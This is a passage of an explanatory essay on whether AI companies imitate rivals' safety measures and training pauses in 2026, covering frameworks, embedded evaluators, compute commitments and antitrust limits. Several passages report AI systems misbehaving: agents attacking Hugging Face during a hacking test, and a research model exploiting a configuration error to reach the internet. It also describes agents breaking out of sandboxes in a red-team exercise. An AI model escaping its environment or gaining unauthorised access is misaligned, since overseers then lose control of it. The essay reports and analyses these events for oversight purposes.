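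Securities law protects investors, whose interests differ from those of competitors. If a company says it has delayed a run but secretly starts on time, its next model will arrive earlier than shareholders expected, which may raise the share price. Shareholders would have little to sue over unless exposure of the lie caused them a loss, and a competitor that had slowed down in response could not sue under this law unless it had bought shares. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore more likely to deter a company from hiding a costly delay than from falsely announcing one.

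A prospectus also describes a company's position only when it is issued, and doesn't oblige the company to keep waiting if a competitor pulls ahead. Investors can sue over later statements too, but they usually have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

### What perplexity figures can establish

Late in November, OpenAI published a record of how well its pretrained models predict text and code, although this gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. OpenAI's Pachocki proposed using these prediction scores to set a common limit that companies would promise not to cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

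OpenAI had a reason to want more openness from others. In a statement on 30 November, it said it was increasingly making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. It gave its own September pause as an example and said the pause had come at "a real competitive cost". If a leading company cannot tell what its competitors are doing, ordinary observation and industry gossip are probably not enough to tell whether a rival has stopped a training run.

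One company's figures are hard to compare with another's. Pachocki acknowledged that developers use different training data and test sets. OpenAI's test set is its own private code. Another company's model might score badly on it because it had never seen code in that style, even if it was better at most other tasks.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which can distort comparisons of loss per token. Suppose one model divides a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens, with an average loss of 0.80 per token, and another divides it into 200 tokens, with an average loss of 0.95. The second model predicted the passage better, because its total loss is 190 and the first model's is 200, even though its loss per token is higher. Dividing total loss by the number of characters corrects for this, giving 0.200 for the first model and 0.190 for the second. TheZvi mentions a concern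 that OpenAI's own graph may not correct for a change in how its models divided text after GPT-4.

An evaluator could test every company's models on the same collection of text, which would have to stay secret because a company that obtained it could train on it and get an artificially good score. The companies would also have to give the evaluator access to their pretrained models, including unreleased ones. This kind of access makes companies nervous because the models are among their most valuable property.

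Even comparable perplexity figures would not show on their own that a company had stopped a run. A company that publishes no new figure may have paused or may be withholding a better result. Unchanged perplexity would also be hard to interpret, because perplexity doesn't capture the gains from later training. Pachocki himself noted that letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity.

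Perplexity would work better for checking a ceiling. Engineers can measure the loss while a model is training, so an evaluator with access to those measurements could give warning before the company crossed an agreed limit. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities to appear at about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test set, though he does not know what they will be. Other companies could not copy that range directly, because the same figure would mean something different on another test set.

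### Chips that cannot train

Professors writing in Mint have proposed a "hardwired pause" that would make frontier training impractical instead of relying on companies to report it honestly. Manufacturers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models but could still make chips for running approved models. Governments would gradually retire older chips.

A chip with one model's weights permanently built in can answer users' questions but cannot learn from them. Such chips already exist, but they soon become outdated as long as companies keep replacing their models. A long pause in training would make them more economical. It would also interfere with reinforcement learning, which a company can continue if it postpones only pretraining.

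The proposal depends on the small number of suppliers in the chip industry. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it buys their mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Governments could track such equipment much more easily than they could find out what an existing chip is calculating.

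The professors believe that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They concede that it might fail without a thorough count of existing training chips, and that governments would have to monitor chip factories strictly. The pause could also turn the owners of approved models into monopolists unless governments regulated them. Because the pause requires agreement and enforcement, its success would not show that restraint works without them.

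One company could not achieve the same result by setting an example. If Anthropic replaced its training chips with ones that could only run finished models, competitors would have good evidence that it had stopped training on the old chips, but they could also buy those chips themselves.

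## Do AI companies copy a competitor's safety practices?

Amodei believes that a company can change its competitors' behaviour by example, a process he calls a "race to the top". In his November essay, he gives this as a large part of the reason for founding Anthropic. Most of the practices he has in mind cost less than stopping a training run, so they should be easier for competitors to copy.

### How a race to the top is supposed to work

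Amodei expects Anthropic to influence the industry partly by publishing safety techniques that others can use and analyses of risk that help the public oversee AI companies. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

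A competitor may copy Anthropic's safety practices without trusting Anthropic, if it notices that it is losing people and believes the practices are the reason. But it may announce a practice without carrying it out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a practice costs $10 million to carry out and $1 million merely to announce, and that it attracts recruits worth $12 million. If recruits cannot tell the difference, the competitor gains $11 million from an empty announcement and only $2 million from the real practice. If they can tell, and ignore empty announcements, the competitor does best to carry out the practice. If the recruits are worth only $8 million, the competitor would lose money by carrying out the practice, so it will not do so in either case.

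Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting thousands of candidates. He does not name the practices or the companies, or count how often a competitor later changed anything. He also has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, suspects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

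The argument would be much weaker if competitors had the practices before Anthropic did, adopted them only under government pressure, or announced them without changing what they did. It would also be weaker if Anthropic abandoned a practice because too few companies had matched it.

Even if this process works, it may also accelerate AI development. Amodei says a leading company can influence others more strongly, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that competitors are then induced to copy Anthropic's pace as well as its precautions, which he considers far too weak to justify the faster pace.

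### The spread of safety frameworks

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. This kind of policy, usually called a frontier safety framework, lists dangerous abilities that a company's models might acquire, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It also describes how the company will test for these abilities and which safeguards it will need if it finds them. Anthropic also promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

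OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic takes credit for encouraging both and says they came "within a few months", although Google's took eight. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that Anthropic got the other two to write frameworks, though he is highly critical of what later happened to Anthropic's own. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, 11 companies in all have followed Anthropic.

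The order of events fits copying, but all three companies were also getting the same outside advice. METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting such policies across the industry and published its own explanation of them a week after Anthropic released its policy. The British government asked leading companies to set out their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Soon after Anthropic's release, OpenAI said in October that it was writing a policy on risk, which could have been a response to Anthropic or to the outside advice.

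Government pressure accounts for much of the later spread of safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul announcement. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, and xAI published a draft. These companies were keeping a promise made in front of governments, so their frameworks are weak evidence that Anthropic's example directly influenced them. Anthropic may still have influenced them indirectly, by giving governments an example of what to ask for. California and New York later passed laws requiring such frameworks.

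Changes in how companies handle their models are better evidence of copying than published frameworks, which are easy to produce. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for help with biological weapons. It notes that some competitors have since introduced similar ones, and OpenAI did so that summer. This was a change in OpenAI's conduct, but OpenAI had already written in 2023 that models able to help with such weapons would need stronger safeguards, and its models were approaching that level at about the same time as Anthropic's. If Anthropic influenced OpenAI's decision to use classifiers, it was probably because Anthropic's 2023 policy influenced OpenAI's framework.

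Anthropic has dropped the most demanding part of its own policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that on 24 February 2026 the company abandoned its promise to stop training a model that passed a danger threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Kaplan told *TIME* that stopping would not have helped anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors", and Anthropic would now hold back a dangerous model only if it had a significant lead.

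Kaplan's explanation is some of the strongest evidence against the race to the top. By then Anthropic had kept its pledge for almost two and a half years, and its main competitors had made similar promises on paper, but Anthropic still did not expect them to stop. In stag hunt terms, years of published frameworks had not made Anthropic trust its competitors enough to hold back.

Companies may also copy one another's exceptions. In October 2024, Anthropic added a note that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved a similar right to adjust its requirements. GovAI worries that others will treat Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their commitments, but on balance it thinks a company should admit its limits rather than leave in place a promise it would not honour.

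### Limits on military use

Three days after Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, it lost the US government as a customer because it would not let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and had given the company until 27 February 2026 to agree.

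When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a measure meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage American systems. The formal designation followed in early March and barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

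On the night of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks. Altman said it reflected the same two principles. But the passages OpenAI published allowed the department to use its models for all lawful purposes. They barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy already required human control, and they tied the limit on surveillance to existing law. Anthropic had wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more. OpenAI argued that it had other protections, since it would run the models on its own cloud systems and keep control of their safety filters.

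The pressures Amodei describes were unusually strong that week. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Within days, OpenAI and the department amended their deal to state explicitly that the department would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman admitted that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

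That amendment is good evidence for Amodei's mechanism, because OpenAI changed a newly signed contract after staff and customers objected. Government pressure cannot easily explain the change, since the department had just punished Anthropic for insisting on limits. But the amendment did not tighten the limit on weapons, and OpenAI had already taken work that Anthropic's refusal made available. A company can attract recruits with a safety practice and still lose its largest customers over it, and a competitor may gain more by serving those customers than by copying the practice.

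### Restricted releases of models that can hack

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave about fifty organisations access so that they could repair important software before similar models became common. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber ability in its Preparedness Framework. It limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refused advanced cyber requests.

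OpenAI had restricted models before, so its limits on Astra may not have been a response to Mythos. In 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. In February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI began a scheme that gave vetted security professionals wider use of its models. Its own framework also called for special safeguards at the Critical level. Showing that Mythos made a difference would require evidence that OpenAI had planned to release Astra's hacking abilities more widely.

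In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that documented work on safety and alignment, measured in weeks of staff time, rose by 77 per cent from January to September. Growth picked up significantly after OpenAI responded to the incident. OpenAI was therefore already changing how it used its staff before Amodei proposed pacing in September, and for a reason that had little to do with copying.

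Both companies gave up some sales. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public altogether, while OpenAI sold Astra without its most dangerous functions. OpenAI's approach costs less, so it is easier to explain by ordinary commercial motives. A company whose product broke into its customers' systems would face lawsuits and new regulation whatever its competitors had done.

### Who admitted embedded evaluators?

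The timing is clearest for embedded evaluators, because Altman responded to Anthropic's commitment on the day Amodei announced it. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Washington time on 12 September. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. At 12.30 p.m. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction but said the details needed work.

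Altman went further than Musk or Hassabis by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Amodei had used the same phrase in an essay that morning, so the essay almost certainly prompted Altman's promise.

The companies also shared a political motive. Berkowitz notes that elections were less than two months away, that members of Congress were demanding action and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. The companies might avoid harsher rules by publicly choosing safety. This motive helps explain why Altman wanted to promise something that weekend, but Anthropic's example better explains why he promised embedded evaluators.

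On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord gave OpenAI a separate reason to let outsiders examine its work, so OpenAI's later actions are harder to attribute to Anthropic's influence. Amodei's proposal, published seventeen days earlier, may have influenced the accord, but the Hugging Face attack had already led many people to demand outside scrutiny.

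When METR's team started work at Anthropic in October, Anthropic cited both its September commitment and the accord. Only METR received employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, began by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards, Channel NewsAsia reported.

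OpenAI followed a month later, on 16 November, with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named four organisations and gave each a different task. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Two of the organisations published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

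| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months examining whether models covertly work against their developers | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
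| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of model alignment | Cannot publish results about unreleased models |

These arrangements are much narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce, whose six weeks began in early December, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to OpenAI's staff and that none could read its internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

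OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet existed for this kind of work, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. The assessors also have some independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish which requests for access the company refused. It will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers cannot keep an unwelcome result to themselves.

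The two companies differ less over what evaluators may publish. Both can remove confidential information from reports, and both let evaluators say so if the removals affected their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the heavily redacted investigation from November, includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

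OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes an earlier METR study with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, for which a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and looked for weaknesses that a rogue model could exploit. Compared with this earlier work, OpenAI's main changes in November were to bring assessors into its offices for weeks or months and to show them more of how it trains and monitors its models.

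OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to launch it. California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging that it had lost control of its AI in 80 incidents. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September, and takes this as a sign that it was retreating to the weaker promise in the accord. He still welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

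Anthropic's example therefore probably led to Altman's promise and may have influenced the form of OpenAI's programme. It is less clear that the example led OpenAI to let in anyone it would otherwise have kept out, because the accord and the summer's incidents also gave it reasons to grant access. In December the first pilots had only just begun, so it was too early to know whether the access would last.

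Anthropic has sometimes followed a competitor. Naam complains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's on its internal use of AI. When Kaplan released measurements of Anthropic's models in December, he credited OpenAI's earlier disclosure. Publishing some figures was a much smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than admitting evaluators or turning down a military contract.

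## Do AI companies slow down when a competitor does?

A company that postpones a training run releases its next model later and may lose customers to competitors that carry on. Those competitors therefore have less reason to copy a pause than to copy a safety framework.

### Two precedents from 2022 and 2023

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research, partly because its leaders worried about setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year. According to *The New York Times*, some OpenAI executives had been in a hurry because they feared a competitor would release a chatbot first. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Anthropic released Claude in March, though at first only to users it had approved, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*.

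Anthropic had not announced that it was holding Claude back, so its decision could hardly have influenced OpenAI. A competitor that knew only that Anthropic had a capable model might well have expected a release within weeks. Osgood wanted states to announce their concessions partly to prevent this kind of misreading. Anthropic's caution did not stop new companies from entering the field either. *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent* notes that Elon Musk founded xAI on 9 March 2023, before Anthropic had released any version of Claude.

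Later that month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Musk. Most of the signatories had no frontier training run to stop, so the letter was closer to protest than to restraint. It also called for a verifiable pause that included all the key companies, so its failure is little evidence of what one company could achieve by pausing first.

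No leading lab paused. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but that was already its plan. Google was training its Gemini model by May and released it in December. Musk's new company released its first chatbot in November.

### The pauses of 2026

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was arguing that a lab should not stop alone. According to Fudan University's account of the company's position, such a lab would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its safety aims. Anthropic favoured a joint pause by leading labs in several countries, with each verifying that the others had stopped. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

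OpenAI paused first. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and on 18 August it said that it had suspended reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. The main events of the following months were:

| Date in 2026 | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Anthropic | Amodei calls on the industry to pace the frontier |
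| 20 September | OpenAI | Pauses training of its most capable models |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 1 October | OpenAI | Resumes training |
| 26 October | Anthropic | Tells investors that it has delayed its next pretraining run |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Mid-November | Google | Releases Gemini 4 Neon |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Amodei describes the delay and announces a 14-day wait |
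| 30 November | OpenAI | Calls for shared limits on superintelligence |

OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws, then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models 11 days after stopping.

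OpenAI later wrote that this pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. It said only that it had stopped to undertake safety and security work and did not mention the incident, so readers of that statement alone might think OpenAI had slowed down as a precaution.

Anthropic says its own delay was precautionary. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time, so it moved pretraining from November to January. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

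During the delay, Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, are also moving to these projects. This second group is about 2 per cent of the roughly 5,300 people Anthropic employed at the end of September, though probably a larger share of its researchers.

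Anthropic also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei called these delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But the company kept selling its existing models and doing smaller-scale research, and it had released updates to its most advanced models three weeks before his essay.

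### Did any company respond to another?

The security failure explains OpenAI's pause in training much better than Amodei's September essay does, although the dates could suggest that the essay persuaded OpenAI to stop. OpenAI paused eight days after he published it, and Altman and Musk had already endorsed his call for a slower pace, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). But OpenAI had also paused in August, before the essay, and was already describing what it was doing as "pacing", as Siegler (2026) noted at the time in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*.

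It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's pause influenced Anthropic. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days into the pause, but OpenAI had not yet made the pause public, so the release is not evidence that Anthropic ignored it. OpenAI announced the pause around 25 September and did not say until 23 October that it had resumed on 1 October. For about three weeks after OpenAI resumed, competitors could therefore have believed that its most capable models were still on hold.

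Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it had recently decided to delay its own run. It may have decided this while OpenAI still seemed to be paused, which would have made waiting look less dangerous. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggests something similar, noting that OpenAI had also lost time to safety problems that autumn. This is speculation, since Amodei does not give OpenAI's pause as a reason and the date of Anthropic's decision is not public.

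Anthropic's competitors did not visibly slow down after its delay. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* advertises a model ranked third on a widely used index of AI ability. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that it was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon* compares it with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, so OpenAI had released that model by then.

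These releases show that Google and OpenAI kept competing for customers, but they are much weaker evidence about the companies' training. Google had probably finished most of the work on Neon before Anthropic disclosed its delay. Neon is also cheaper, faster and less capable than Google's strongest model, so Google may not have needed a new frontier pretraining run to make it. Google could have released Neon on schedule and quietly postponed a larger run.

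There is even less evidence about Meta and Musk's company, SpaceXAI. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) mentions no competitor other than OpenAI that delayed training. A company can postpone a run without telling anyone, but Musk had publicly backed a slower pace and would have had good reason to announce a delay.

OpenAI's statement of 30 November is the nearest thing to a reply to Amodei's essay of the same day, though it was probably not written in response. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how capable AI should become relative to people, and said companies should have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. OpenAI had already proposed the measure behind these limits a week earlier. The statement did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or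 what would happen to a company that exceeded it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), and it announced no new delay.

Google and OpenAI had little time to respond. They could have read about the delay in Anthropic's share prospectus from 26 October, but it appeared in a list of risks to investors, with no invitation to follow. They had only a few days to respond to Amodei's essay before early December. Gorbachev took eight days to answer Bush in 1991, but he had been proposing similar cuts for years. A company with a training run planned for spring might not have to decide before then whether to postpone it.

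Amodei's essay was also aimed mainly at lawmakers. He presented Anthropic's actions as first steps towards voluntarily following the rules he wanted Congress to pass, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. If Congress passes such a law, competitors will have to slow down, and Anthropic's delay may have helped the law pass by showing that a leading company could operate under the rules.

### How much time the delays would gain

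Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, used a model to estimate that the postponement will delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the six weeks. They think this is a slight underestimate.

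The estimate is low largely because of the overhang described earlier, since Anthropic's researchers can apply the methods they discover during the delay to the postponed run. Amodei measures the delay to one product, which matters to customers, while Lifland measures the delay to abilities that might be several model generations away.

Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for research on its successors. He estimates its effect on two milestones: an AI system that matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate their work, and one that can do nearly all white-collar jobs. If Anthropic kept the wait in place throughout the period in which AI systems increasingly speed up their own development, the first milestone would come about two weeks later and the second about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about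 two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

Making researchers wait before they use each new model gains more time than postponing one pretraining run, because each model speeds up the research that leads to the next and the delay is repeated every time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model lets researchers work 10 per cent faster than the one before. If they have to use the old model for another 14 days each time, they lose about 1.4 days of progress per model, or two weeks over ten models.

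These figures are medians of wide ranges, and the model behind them describes a process nobody has yet observed from beginning to end. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls a generous assumption. Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier, and the company describes it as an experiment. If competitors don't adopt it, one of them may reach the milestones first, and the rest of the world would gain less time than Anthropic gave up.

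If Lifland is roughly right about the pretraining delay, it is also a weak signal, because a company that intended to race could accept losing two or three days. A competitor that trusted Lifland's estimate would therefore learn little about Anthropic's intentions. A competitor more worried about losing sales for six weeks would find the same delay more convincing.

### Customers, staff and money

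Anthropic warned in its prospectus that pausing training could delay revenue as well as technical progress, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). This risk is plausible, although companies list every risk they can think of in such documents. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz considers this slow for the company and blames it partly on customers who disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, a company with a weaker model can lose business within months, whatever made it weaker.

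A complete halt would cost far more than a pretraining delay. Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. That averages about $120 million to $180 million a day, whether or not it uses the chips. A company that postpones only pretraining can use the chips for other work, so it avoids most of this waste.

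Anthropic can also survive a delay. It had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Amodei, as quoted by Tech Trenches, has written that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June. By late October, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic clearly had the best model on the market again. This recovery suggests that a leading company can lose a few months without falling permanently behind, though one case does not prove that delays are harmless.

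Longer delays would conflict with what Anthropic has told its shareholders. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic describes AI-driven research as the core of its business and warns that it will lose to rivals without it. He also concludes from the prospectus that, apart from admitting evaluators, Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. Its pretraining delay is a small exception to that position, and a waiting period long enough to slow AI-driven research substantially would be a much larger one.

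A pause could drive away researchers who want to train the most advanced models. It could also help a company keep those who think the race is too fast, and Siegler notes that some employees of leading labs had called for a slower pace by August. There is little public evidence of either effect. Anthropic's pretraining staff still had other work to do during the delay, so it was a weak test of whether a pause would make them leave.

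Apart from money, some people at Anthropic may fear losing the lead because they think AI is less likely to turn out well if a competitor builds it first. RogerDearnaley gives the illustrative figures of an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if Anthropic is first and 60 per cent if a competitor is. Suppose that Anthropic would lose its lead by stopping alone, and that a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 90 per cent. If *q* is the probability that competitors will follow, stopping is the better choice when 0.9*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) is more than 0.8, which means *q* must be more than 2/3. The leaders of several companies could all refuse to stop first because each thinks their own company is the safest, although at most one of them can be right.

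### Was the delay publicity?

The newsletter Tech Trenches treats Amodei's essay as marketing. He published it 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and his September essay came out ten days before Opus 5.5. The newsletter finds that warnings about AI appeared close to product launches or fundraising throughout 2026, but admits it cannot prove anyone planned this.

The pattern is weak evidence because Anthropic had so many launches and financial events. Tech Trenches lists four between the two essays: the release of Opus 5.5, the prospectus, the November model releases and the share listing. Of the 80 days from 12 September to 30 November, 69 fell within 11 days of at least one of these events, so an essay published on a random day would probably have looked just as suspicious.

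Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 or 8 per cent on the morning of the essay, but this is very weak evidence that the delay did the company little harm. Investors had known about the delay for five weeks, and index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason. If Anthropic had wanted to use the delay to sell shares, it could have promoted it before the listing, but at that time it described the delay only as a risk.

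A more ordinary explanation is that Anthropic would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asks whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and moved on to the next stage. Others reply that an employee would probably expose a false claim, and that Anthropic would be sacrificing its reputation for a minor gain. These replies make an invented delay unlikely, but they are less convincing against a real delay that barely slowed Anthropic because it suited the schedule, since employees would have no lie to expose.

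A delay can be real even if it also helps the company's image. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the short term. The motive matters to competitors mainly because it helps them predict what Anthropic will do next. If it delayed the run for publicity, it will probably be less willing to wait once the publicity fades or a competitor gets ahead.

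### Could companies slow down together?

Companies that would lose too much by slowing down alone might agree to slow down together, but competition law restricts such agreements. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay new products could be one. A safety motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would endanger the public. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

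Unilateral restraint is much safer legally than an agreement between competitors. If one company postpones a training run and a competitor sees this and independently does the same, American courts do not treat the parallel behaviour alone as proof of a conspiracy. They may infer one if there is other evidence, such as a company acting against its own interest in a way that makes sense only if its competitors do likewise. An expensive pause that benefits a company only if others match it could therefore look like the result of a secret deal, although the expense would also make it a convincing signal.

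Even a public invitation to a competitor can create antitrust problems. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, because it had used a call with investors to propose an end to a price war with its only rival. Although an appeal to slow down dangerous research is very different from an offer to raise prices, a company's lawyers might still advise against saying publicly, "We will delay our next model by three months if you delay yours."

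Competitors can legally lobby together for a law that slows all of them, as Amodei's proposals would. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. Courts usually look more favourably on shared safety standards than on agreements to limit production. Congress could also exempt a joint slowdown from antitrust law. The Supreme Court made clear in a 1940 case about oil companies that informal encouragement from officials does not provide such an exemption, so the White House accord would probably not protect companies that agreed among themselves to delay training.

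The law gives companies a good reason not to negotiate a pause in private, but it does not explain why no competitor has visibly matched Anthropic's delay. Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI could each have lawfully postponed one of their own training runs.

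## Would an American slowdown change what China does?

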